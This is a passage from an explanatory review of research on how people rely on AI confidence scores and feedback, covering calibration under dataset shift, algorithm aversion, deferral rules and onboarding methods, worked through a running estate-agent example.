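odds that the model is right = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [h ÷ (1 − h)]

This gives 9 ÷ 3 for a flat, or three to one in favour of the model, and 1.5 ÷ 3 for a large house, or two to one in favour of the agent. The agent should therefore follow the model on flats and overrule it on large houses, although the screen shows "90%" for both. An agent who always trusts the score gets 84 answers right, while one who overrules the model on large houses gets 87.

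### How people use the scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), the best-known early test of confidence displays, used familiar inputs and a well-calibrated model. It asked 72 participants to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model.

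Participants who saw the scores chose the model's answer more often when its score was above 80%. Those who did not see them relied on the model about equally at every score. The scores therefore helped people decide when to trust the model, but did not make their final answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the model found the same cases hard. Participants who rejected a low-scoring prediction had no better answer, and they already rarely disagreed with high-scoring ones. In a second experiment, showing how each feature contributed to the prediction improved neither trust nor accuracy, though the experiment had only nine new participants and could easily have missed an effect.

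More recent studies have found that a displayed score can also change how confident people are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's displayed confidence and stayed there after the AI was removed. This made most participants' self-confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. An agent who often sees "90%" might therefore become surer of their own judgement, including on large houses.

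*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which exaggerating an AI's confidence improved people's accuracy. That can happen when people ignore good advice too often, but the same exaggeration would make people less accurate where the advice is worse than their own judgement.

With feedback, people can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 participants judge whether an AI was right, with its confidence score as the only useful clue. When the scores were too high, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. For participants whose AI was probably wrong when its score was high, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them failed to learn the pattern.

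Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed score

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The term b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its score, and both change with feedback. Each participant faced one fixed pattern of scores, so the experiment did not test scores that are reliable for some inputs but not others. The equation has no term for the kind of input, so someone who learned this way from the mixture of homes would come to read "90%" as roughly 84% for all of them, which is somewhat too low for flats and far too high for large houses.

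### How calibration fails outside the training data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of producing confidence scores on images, text and data about online adverts. With every method, both accuracy and the quality of the scores got worse as the inputs moved further from the training data. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for two standard collections of photographs under 80 kinds and degrees of distortion, such as blurring. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

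| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, that start from different random values. Temperature scaling is a cheaper correction, which developers apply after training. With two possible answers it is

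score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s/T))

where s is the strength of the network's preference for its answer. Developers choose the constant T to make the scores match the results on familiar cases. Suppose the model's uncorrected score was 95% for every home in the example. A T of 1.34 lowers this to 90%, which is right for flats. For large houses, T would have to be about 7.3 to lower the score to 60%, and no record of flats could reveal that.

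In one test similar to the example of the homes, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then added DNA from 60 other classes to the test data. Among predictions with confidence scores of at least 90%, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Some errors were unavoidable because the new classes weren't among the possible answers, but a good confidence score would have been low in those cases.

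Networks can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs even though Kang and colleagues found that their predictions drift towards a constant, less confident output. Confidence scores can fall and still be too high if accuracy falls faster.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that image models newer than those Ovadia and colleagues tested tended to give confidence scores that were too low on familiar photographs. On a new collection of similar photographs, the newer models' calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Unfamiliar inputs still raised scores relative to accuracy, but for the newer models this partly offset their initial underconfidence.

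Correcting that caution can therefore make scores less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model's confidence score is 80% on familiar cases, where it is right 90% of the time, and 75% on distorted ones, where it is right 75% of the time. Temperature scaling that raises the 80% to 90% will also raise the 75% to about 85%, which is too high. Hekler and colleagues found this kind of harm under severe distortion, where temperature scaling raised one model's calibration error by 3.4 points. They also warn that results from web photographs may not carry over to medical images.

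For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models and tested them on data with realistic changes, such as a hospital's switch to a different scanner. Models built on large, general-purpose image models had more accurate confidence scores on both familiar and shifted data, and ensembles helped further. But methods that improved the scores on shifted data often made them worse on familiar data. A developer may be reluctant to accept that trade-off if nearly all inputs are familiar.

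In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that classify satellite images, temperature scaling still left the calibration error under heavy cloud at about 40 points. Language models have a similar weakness. *CALIBER* (2026) presents a training method that improves their confidence scores. Part of the benefit carries over to new kinds of question, but the paper concludes that calibration on such questions "remains challenging".

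### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

If people gain little from seeing confidence scores, a system could use the scores to decide which cases people see at all. Agarwal and colleagues propose a rule for this and tested it on fact-checking. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. Following the AI gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide alone whenever

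max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and people should decide the other cases.

To estimate V, the researchers had 1,501 participants each check 30 statements with the help of GPT-4o. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. The researchers then predicted the accuracy of different arrangements.

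| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 67.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.8% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested five arrangements, including the four in the table that involve people, and each came within 1.6 points of its predicted accuracy. Dividing the cases between people and the AI helped, but showing people the AI's estimates for the cases they were given added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, people would receive far fewer statements, and the best division of work would be barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

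### When the confident cases are unfamiliar

The rule assumes that the AI's estimates are calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated them against the answers in their database and drew the statements for both experiments from that same database. They also removed statements whose truth changes over time, about which an AI's knowledge can go out of date. The experiments therefore support the rule for familiar inputs.

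The researchers note that a designer who has the correct answers to past cases can recalibrate the AI, even if the data shift slowly. That would not help with the first large houses, because there are no past cases for them. A designer who relied on calibration from flats would be making the assumption that Ovadia and colleagues found unsafe.

With the same thresholds, the rule would leave all 100 homes in the example to the model, because its confidence score is 90% for each. The model would be right on 12 of the 20 large houses, whereas the agent would have been right on 15. The rule would remove the agent from the cases where their judgement was most useful. This would not be visible in the average, since the model's 84% overall is still better than the agent's 75%. If q is the share of large houses, the model's accuracy is 0.9 − 0.3q, which stays above 75% until half of the homes are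 large.

Letting the agent see every case would not by itself solve the problem. An agent who believes the model's "90%" will follow the model whenever they disagree and will also get 12 large houses right. People may examine a case less closely when the AI is confident. Agarwal and colleagues' participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%. But they gave the AI's estimates too little weight, which could offer some protection when those estimates are too confident.

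A better rule would check whether the input is familiar before using the score. If the model decided the flats and the agent decided the large houses without seeing the score, they would get 87 right. An imperfect check would keep part of this gain. If it sent 18 of the 20 large houses to the agent, but also 8 of the 80 flats, the expected number of correct decisions would be 85.5.

As with the short biographies in Liu and colleagues' study, handing unfamiliar cases to people helps only if they are more accurate on those cases than the model is. A designer therefore needs to estimate how accurate both people and the model are on such cases, and a confidence score doesn't provide either estimate.

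## How feedback during practice changes overall reliance

People who work with a model for a while get feedback on its accuracy beyond its confidence scores. They may learn whether its predictions were right, see a score for a batch of cases, or notice how often it agrees with them. This feedback often changes how much they follow the model on all cases, including kinds the feedback didn't cover.

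### Four kinds of feedback

In the earlier example, the model that predicts whether a home will sell within a month is right on 72 of 80 flats but only 12 of 20 large houses. An estate agent working alone is right three times in four on both. The agent would learn different things about the model from each of four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the agent learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
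| Outcome of each case | Whether each home sold within a month | Whether an error was bad luck or a lasting fault |
| Summary score | The model was right on 84 homes, the agent on 75 | The model's poor record on large houses |
| Stated accuracy | The developer measured 90% accuracy, on flats | Any result for large houses |
| Agreement | The model and the agent gave the same answer for 67 homes | Which answers were right |

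Outcomes are the most informative, because the agent can use them to count the model's successes separately for flats and large houses, if the agent thinks to. Stated accuracy usually comes from held-out data, which the developer set aside from the same source as the training data. It can therefore be correct but irrelevant to a new kind of input.

Agreement seems to reveal nothing about accuracy, but it can. If there are two possible answers and the errors of the model and the agent are unrelated, they agree with probability

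agreement = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − h)

where p is the model's accuracy and h is the agent's. With h at 75%, they agree on 70% of flats and 55% of large houses, so the agent could notice that something is wrong with the large houses before a single one has sold. This fails in two situations. If the agent is only guessing (h = 50%), agreement is 50% however good the model is. And if the agent makes the same mistakes as the model, they agree every time, including on the eight large houses that both get wrong.

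### Seeing an algorithm err

The best-known experiments on outcome feedback suggest that people give up on algorithms too readily. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies with 2,367 participants in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In three, participants used application data to predict how business school students had ranked in their class, as a percentile. In the other two, they predicted where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

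Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 10 or 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answers, another saw the model's forecasts and the true answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. The person was the participant in three studies and a stranger in the other.

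People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students, and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about the airline passengers. Yet in all four studies, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these participants chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies.

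Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in every study, but seeing a person's errors lowered confidence in the person in only one, even though those errors were larger. Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That could justify forgiving a person's errors when feedback lets the person improve, but nobody received any feedback during the paid forecasts.

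Some of the lost confidence corrected unrealistic expectations. In the larger airline study, participants without practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only about 6 correctly. Participants who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was closer but still too high. The model was still the better choice, since people ranked only about 2 states exactly right.

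Participants in these studies had to follow the model on all forecasts or none, so the results show how errors affect overall reliance but not whether people would have overruled the model in the right cases. The practice and paid cases came from the same pool, so the errors were not a sign that the inputs differed from the training data.

### When an error is a good reason to withdraw

Whether people should stop following an algorithm after an error depends on what they already knew about it and what they could follow instead. Suppose the estate agent has just received the model. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is right about 90% of local homes, and a 40% chance that it is right about only 60% of them. Its expected accuracy is then 78%, slightly better than the agent's own 75%. If its first prediction turns out wrong, Bayes' rule gives

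chance that the model is the good one = (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.27

The expected accuracy falls to 68%, so the agent is right to stop following the model until more results come in. But if the model has already been right 84 times out of 100, one more error lowers its success rate only to 83%, and the agent has no reason to change anything. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants who saw both sets of forecasts were in the second situation, with a short record that favoured the model.

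An error on an unfamiliar input should reduce reliance on the model only for similar inputs. If the model does badly on large houses, the agent should overrule it only on those, because the errors are no evidence that it is bad at flats. An agent who gave up on the model altogether would be right on 75 of the 100 homes, compared with 84 for one who always followed it.

### Algorithm appreciation

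In other experiments, people favoured algorithms over human advisers, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called algorithm appreciation. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) summarises the results as showing that people trusted predictions about the popularity of music, romantic matches and other outcomes more when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's prediction and their own.

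The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in the human forecaster. Aversion developed once participants saw the model's errors. They were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, which resembles the weaker preference that Logg and colleagues found. That comparison is between two separate studies, so it is only suggestive.

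Expectations probably also explain part of the aversion. People who expect an algorithm to be almost perfect will be disappointed by its first mistakes, while people who know that it is right 70% of the time should be less bothered by a few. But a simple wish for perfect answers can't explain all of the aversion. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. Among these participants, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform, but only 55% did if they had.

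### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin and colleagues tested how much a model's stated accuracy matters once people have seen how the model performs. In their first experiment, 1,994 participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy on held-out data and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

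All of these accuracy figures were true. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out cases, and chose 40 events for which all four made identical predictions. Participants who saw a higher figure trusted the model more and switched to its answer more often, although all participants received the same advice.

Halfway through, participants saw a summary of their own accuracy and the model's observed accuracy, which was always 80%. The model's stated accuracy had less effect after that, but it still had some. In a second experiment, stated accuracy still had an effect when the model had been right every time in the first half, but had little or no effect when the model had been right only 55% of the time. A third experiment showed that observed accuracy changed people's trust whatever the stated accuracy was.

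The accuracy people observe during practice deserves more weight when the new cases differ from the held-out ones. If the cases are alike, a score of 80% on 20 of them is weak evidence against a figure of 90% based on 500, because a model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 right about 13% of the time by chance. But if the 20 cases are all large houses and the 500 were all flats, the 20 are the only relevant evidence, and the agent should largely ignore the stated figure. Participants in the speed-dating experiments could not tell whether their cases resembled the held-out ones.

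Yin and colleagues also examined how people's trust changed after they saw a summary of their own score and the model's. People seemed to compare the two and trust the model more if its score was higher, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. This exploratory analysis suggests a more sensible reaction than the one in *Algorithm Aversion*. The reason may be that these participants saw total scores instead of a series of individual errors.

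Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence in individual predictions did. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand stated accuracy but did not necessarily improve their reliance on the system.

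### When outcomes make people worse

Telling people the outcome of every case gives them the most information, but they can misread it. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), asked 1,156 people to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and 732 people to estimate the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases, giving a risk from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The researchers scored each answer as

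score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average scores were as follows.

| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw its prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who saw its prediction, then the outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| People who answered first, then saw its prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
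| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants who learned the outcomes did worse than those who saw only the algorithm's predictions. When participants made predictions about defendants, the feedback eliminated almost all the benefit of having an algorithm. Those who received feedback gave the same answer as the algorithm in 43% of first cases, before they had seen any outcome, but in only 26% of later cases on average. They also began to answer 0% far more often.

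Green and Chen suggest that people started to treat their own predictions as yes-or-no answers because every outcome was a yes or a no. This lowers their expected score under the scoring rule. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, predicting 30% earns an expected score of 0.79 and predicting 0% earns 0.70. But each defendant is either rearrested or not, so a prediction of 30% never matches the outcome exactly, and someone who judges the algorithm case by case will think it is wrong every time. Feedback might do less damage when people predict prices, because a good prediction can come close to the outcome.

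Green and Chen also found no condition in which more confident participants made better predictions, or in which participants who had seen the algorithm do better rated it as more accurate. In a few conditions, the relationship was reversed. Participants also generally did not rely more on the algorithm in cases where its predictions were better.

These results are weaker evidence about human judgement than they first appear. Only one condition included outcomes, so most participants had no direct evidence of their own accuracy or the algorithm's. Everyone also worked with the same algorithm, and its accuracy differed between participants only because they saw different sets of 40 cases, which makes the differences hard to detect. Even so, participants who learned the outcomes were no better at judging accuracy than the others.

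Participants who answered before seeing the algorithm's prediction gave better first answers than people who never saw the algorithm (0.772 against 0.750 for defendants), apparently because they had also learned from its predictions for earlier cases. This helps as long as those predictions are accurate, but an estate agent who learned to price homes from a model that undervalues large houses would undervalue them too.

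### Comparing scores on easy and hard cases

People can use an algorithm selectively when they know its accuracy and can tell which cases they find hard. Researchers in Sydney showed this in three experiments with students, published in 2022. In most of the experiments, students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. The researchers told them from the start that a computer aid was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays. Working alone, the students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and 52% on hard ones.

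If half the displays were hard and half easy, a student who always followed the aid would be right 70% of the time, one who never followed it 73.5%, and one who followed it only on hard displays 82.5%. The students partly followed this last strategy. In the second experiment, where they had to request the aid's answer and wait a second for it, they requested it on 30% to 40% of hard displays but only 8% of easy ones. Students who had practised on hard displays and seen how badly they did requested it more often on those displays.

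Whether comparing scores caused this is less clear. In the second experiment, some students saw a summary of their own accuracy on easy and hard displays after each block, but this did not consistently change how often they used the aid. In the third, the summary also gave the aid's accuracy, and students requested its answer on about half of the hard displays. They were right on 63% to 65% of these, below the 70% they could have achieved by always following the aid. Explicit advice to use the aid for every hard display made no significant difference either.

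The students who saw the aid make more errors on easy displays at the start were about as likely to use it later on hard displays as those who saw fewer. Perhaps they expected errors because they had been told the 70% figure, which would fit the expectations account.

The students asked for help when a case felt hard, and this rule worked because the aid was equally accurate on both kinds of display. That condition often fails for unfamiliar inputs. A house of 160 square metres may feel hard to an agent who has sold only flats, but the model is also less accurate on it. An agent who followed the students' rule would rely on the model most when its predictions are worst.

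### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Feedback is often unavailable or slow to arrive. A college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, and the results of a long-term investment take years to appear. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) suspected that without feedback, people judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

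Their first experiment used the speed-dating task again, with 301 participants. In the first 20 cases, most people gave the same answer and felt sure of it, though it was wrong in six. The researchers created three models that agreed with the usual answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three were right 70% of the time, because each disagreed with the usual answer as many times when that answer was right as when it was wrong. Participants then judged 10 harder cases on which the three models gave identical advice, and never learned how accurate any of the models had been.

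Participants followed the model more on the harder cases if it had agreed with them more often. They also thought it was more accurate, although it was not. Agreement raised their overall reliance, both where the advice was right and where it was wrong, and they showed no sign of being better at telling right advice from wrong. The model that always agreed was right only as often as people were, and it made all six of the mistakes they had made confidently.

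In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 participants after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants then relied more on the model if they were told 80%, and its past agreement with them no longer had a detectable effect. In a third experiment, the effects of agreement and disagreement also depended on how sure participants had been of their own answers. Disagreement on cases they felt sure about reduced their later reliance only if they had also felt sure about the cases where the model agreed with them.

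A later study, *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), found a much smaller effect. Homophily is the tendency to favour those who resemble oneself. The study had 493 participants predict whether defendants would be rearrested. In the first half, the researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the advice matched the participant's own answer on nine, five or one of 10 hard cases. In the second half, everyone received advice from the same model. Past agreement had little effect on how much participants followed this advice, but it made them more confident in their own predictions when they received no outcome feedback.

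The difference between the two studies makes sense if people use agreement roughly as the formula suggests they should. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were unsure and were right only 45% of the time. Because those people were nearly guessing, the model's agreement with them was almost no evidence of its accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues also told participants that the model was well calibrated, which may have made agreement less important, as the accuracy score did in Lu and Yin's study. But they spread their participants over 18 conditions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

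Half of the participants in this study also learned the outcomes during the first half of the task, and they followed the model less in the second half. Among participants whose model had rarely agreed with them, final answers matched the model's predictions 66% of the time for those who had learned the outcomes and 76% of the time for those who had not. This matches the drop that Green and Chen found. In both studies, the task was one where even a good model is often wrong.

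Agreement with a model is a particularly risky reason to trust it on unfamiliar inputs, because people who make the same mistakes as the model will trust it more as a result.

### When the advice gets worse during use

In all these experiments, the algorithm's quality either stayed the same or changed without the researchers intending to test the effect. But a shift in the data can make a model worse after people have come to depend on it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public datasets with 1,074 participants to measure how well people cope with bad advice. The AI's quality changed during use in only one dataset. In that experiment, 100 people chose chess moves over 30 trials, and for one group the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after trial 20.

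In the ten trials before the drop, this group's final choice was a good move 69.6% of the time. In the next five trials the figure was 20.8%, and in the last five it was 32.8%. The moves that participants chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the advice was to blame. Liu summarises such a decline as the average share of earlier performance that people keep:

share kept = (20.8 ÷ 69.6 + 32.8 ÷ 69.6) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.385

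Only 8.3% of the participants for whom Liu calculated individual scores got back to at least 90% of their earlier performance by the last five trials.

Part of this loss was unavoidable because the earlier 69.6% included the benefit of good advice, which disappeared once the advice turned bad. A fairer test of people's judgement would compare their final success rate with the rate they would have achieved by ignoring the AI from trial 21 onwards. Still, their 20.8% success rate is about what they would have achieved by following the AI every time.

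The cause of the partial recovery is uncertain, because Liu does not report what feedback the chess players received. If they learned the outcome of each move, a slow response would be partly reasonable. Suppose a player starts with a 1% suspicion that the AI's accuracy has collapsed from 80% to 20%. Each wrong piece of advice multiplies the odds of a collapse by four, and each right one divides them by four. After five trials with four errors, the suspicion is only 39%, but after ten trials with eight errors it is 98%. If the players never learned the outcomes, recovering at all would be more impressive, because they could only have noticed that the AI had begun to suggest moves that looked bad to them.

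In the experiments behind two of the other datasets, 5 of the 24 pieces of advice were misleading, and the quality of the advice did not change partway through. Liu does not say what feedback these participants had either. The table gives the results for 244 non-experts who judged art and 223 participants in a dermatology task, who averaged 15.5 years of experience in the field.

| | Art | Dermatology |
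|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing misleading advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after seeing it | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Changed a wrong answer to right advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Misleading advice did less harm in the dermatology task than in the art task, but the dermatology participants also made much less use of good advice. They may have been less influenced by any advice, good or bad, though the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Comparing participants within the art task gives better evidence. Those who did best on the five cases with misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42), so much of their apparent resistance to bad advice was probably a reluctance to take any advice.

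## Whether practice teaches people where an algorithm fails

In most of the feedback experiments, people relied on the algorithm about equally for all inputs. To correct its predictions for unfamiliar inputs, they need to learn which ones it gets wrong and in which direction. Practice can teach them this only if it includes such inputs or if they make a correct assumption about cases they haven't seen.

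### Twenty accurate predictions

Suppose an estate agent compares the house-price model's predictions with 20 recent sales, all of homes between 40 and 120 square metres, and finds every prediction close to the sale price. The agent now has to price a larger house and has two theories. Larger houses may come with land, so that each square metre above 120 adds €3,450 instead of the model's €3,000. Or few local buyers may be able to afford a large house, so that each extra square metre adds only €2,550.

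| Floor area | Model's prediction | Expected price if large houses come with land | Expected price if few buyers can afford them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m² | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| 120 m² | 410 | 410 | 410 |
| 125 m² | 425 | 427.25 | 422.75 |
| 160 m² | 530 | 548 | 512 |
| 200 m² | 650 | 686 | 614 |

The theories agree on all 20 practice sales but require opposite corrections for the house of 160 square metres, +18 and −18. By Bayes' rule,

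odds of the land theory after practice = odds before practice × (probability of the sales under the land theory ÷ probability under the other theory)

For homes of up to 120 square metres the ratio in brackets is exactly 1, so 20,000 such sales would not change the odds. An agent who thinks both theories are equally likely should leave the prediction at 530, even though it is wrong by 18 under either theory.

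Sales outside the range change the odds. Suppose sale prices vary around the expected price with a standard deviation of 30. A house of 125 square metres that sells for 427.25 raises the odds of the land theory by only 1%. A house of 160 square metres that sells for 548 doubles them, and one of 200 square metres that sells for 686 raises them about 18-fold. The agent can therefore learn more from one sale far outside the range than from many just beyond its edge.

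Without such sales, the agent has to assume something. The agent can use what land costs in the town to decide whether to adjust the 530 up or down, whereas knowing that models tend to do worse outside their training range is only a reason to be less sure of it.

### Errors that follow a simple rule

When practice does include the model's failures, people still have to find the pattern in them. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (unrelated to the satellite-image study of the same name), tested which patterns people can find. Participants judged whether objects on a virtual assembly line were defective. They could accept the advice of an AI called Marvin or press a button that worked out the answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for pressing the button. The researchers had chosen the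 rule for defects at random, so participants could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

One participant faced the same problem as the agent. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After an early mistake, the participant learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting wrong advice about small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant. The early feedback fitted "small red circles" and "small circles" equally well. More feedback resolved the ambiguity only because small blue circles kept appearing.

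Participants earned more when one combination of features, such as red squares, described all the errors than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin was always right outside the pattern, the share of participants who made the best choice rose over the rounds, even if Marvin was sometimes right inside the pattern as well. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% of the time outside it, that share stayed close to half.

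The payments may explain some of that last result. Outside the pattern, accepting advice that is right 85% of the time earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin is always right. A participant who had spotted the pattern could still press the button every time and lose very little. The study also had only 25 people per condition, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably overstates how well people learned.

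Marvin was wrong above 120 square metres, and about half of its users failed to learn even this simple rule. Errors on unfamiliar inputs are rarely so consistent. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the ICPSR model was wrong for about 32% of the older defendants and 45% of the young ones. A researcher would need roughly 200 defendants of each kind, with known outcomes, to detect that difference reliably, so someone who practises on 20 has little chance of noticing it.

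### Updates that undo what people have learned

What people learn about a model's errors may no longer be true after its developer retrains it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if what users have learned from experience still holds. They measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right.

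The model that predicts whether a home will sell within a month is right on 72 of 80 flats and 12 of 20 large houses. An agent who has learned to overrule it on large houses gets 87 of the 100 homes right, compared with the model's 84. Suppose the developer then adds large houses to the training data.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flats right (of 80) | 72 | 68 |
| Large houses right (of 20) | 12 | 19 |
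| Model alone | 84 | 87 |
| Agent who still overrules it on large houses | 87 | 83 |

The new model gets three more homes right, but the agent gets four fewer right, because the agent trusts the model on the flats it now gets wrong and ignores it on the large houses it now gets right. Yet if the new model keeps all the old model's other correct answers, its compatibility is 80 ÷ 84, or 95%, which makes the update look harmless.

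Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for compatibility. A developer could also tell users what has changed. One sentence about the new large houses in the training data might help the agent more than months of practice with the old model.

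### Choosing examples that teach

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) deliberately choose the cases people practice on, whereas ordinary practice shows them whichever cases come up. They assume that people start with some habit for when to use the AI, apply the lesson from each example to similar cases, and fall back on the habit when no example is similar enough.

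The program selects examples from a collection of cases with known answers, as follows.

1. For each case, it works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. For each possible example, and each possible reach of its lesson, it calculates how many errors the imagined learner would still make across the whole collection.
3. It adds the example that lowers the errors most, then repeats the search for the next one.

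If the same decision is right for every case within a lesson's reach, this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction in errors. For example, if an untaught person makes 30 errors in 100 cases and the best possible set of examples would reduce that to 10, the chosen set leaves at most 17.4. This guarantee applies to the imagined learner, and real people may learn differently. The program also needs information about how accurate the person is on different kinds of case. In simulations, replacing that information with random guesses removed most of the benefit.

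Teaching an example takes four steps. The person answers the question, then sees whether they and the AI were right. Next, they see two contrasting cases that mark the limits of the lesson, along with some typical words. Finally, they write a rule in their own words.

Mozannar and colleagues tried this with questions about Wikipedia passages and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, the kind of pattern that Marvin's users learned best. Fifty people studied nine examples and then faced 15 questions. They either answered each question themselves or handed it to the AI without seeing its answer. They scored 58.2 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for 50 people who had no lessons but could see the AI's answers, so the lessons roughly made up for not seeing the answers. Taught participants did better on the questions they kept (67.6 against 57.6) and worse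 on those they handed over (50.7 against 57.8).

Only 25 of the 50 participants wrote down the right lessons, such as that the AI was bad at a particular topic. They scored 62.8, against 53.5 for the other half. Careful readers probably write down better lessons and also answer more questions correctly, so the lessons may not explain the whole gap.

The program's collection of cases limits what it can teach about unfamiliar inputs. If the collection contains no large houses, the program cannot choose one as an example, and its selection doesn't account for errors on large houses. An agent who later encounters one would decide whether to rely on the algorithm the same way as before the lessons, as the researchers' model assumes.

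### Teaching where to use the AI and where to ignore it

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, teach people rules about groups of cases, such as to ignore the AI on pictures of highways at night. They record how accurate people are alone and when they choose to use the AI. A program then converts each case into a list of numbers, giving similar pictures or texts similar numbers, and searches for groups of similar cases where people would do better if they used the AI more or less than they do by default.

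A language model next describes each region in words, starting from 15 cases inside the region and five outside it. The program finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to exclude the first and include the second. In one example, "the highway during the night" became an uncongested highway at night, because busy city streets had fitted the first version too well. In the lessons, people try a case from each region, get feedback, and then see the description, a gallery of similar cases, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region.

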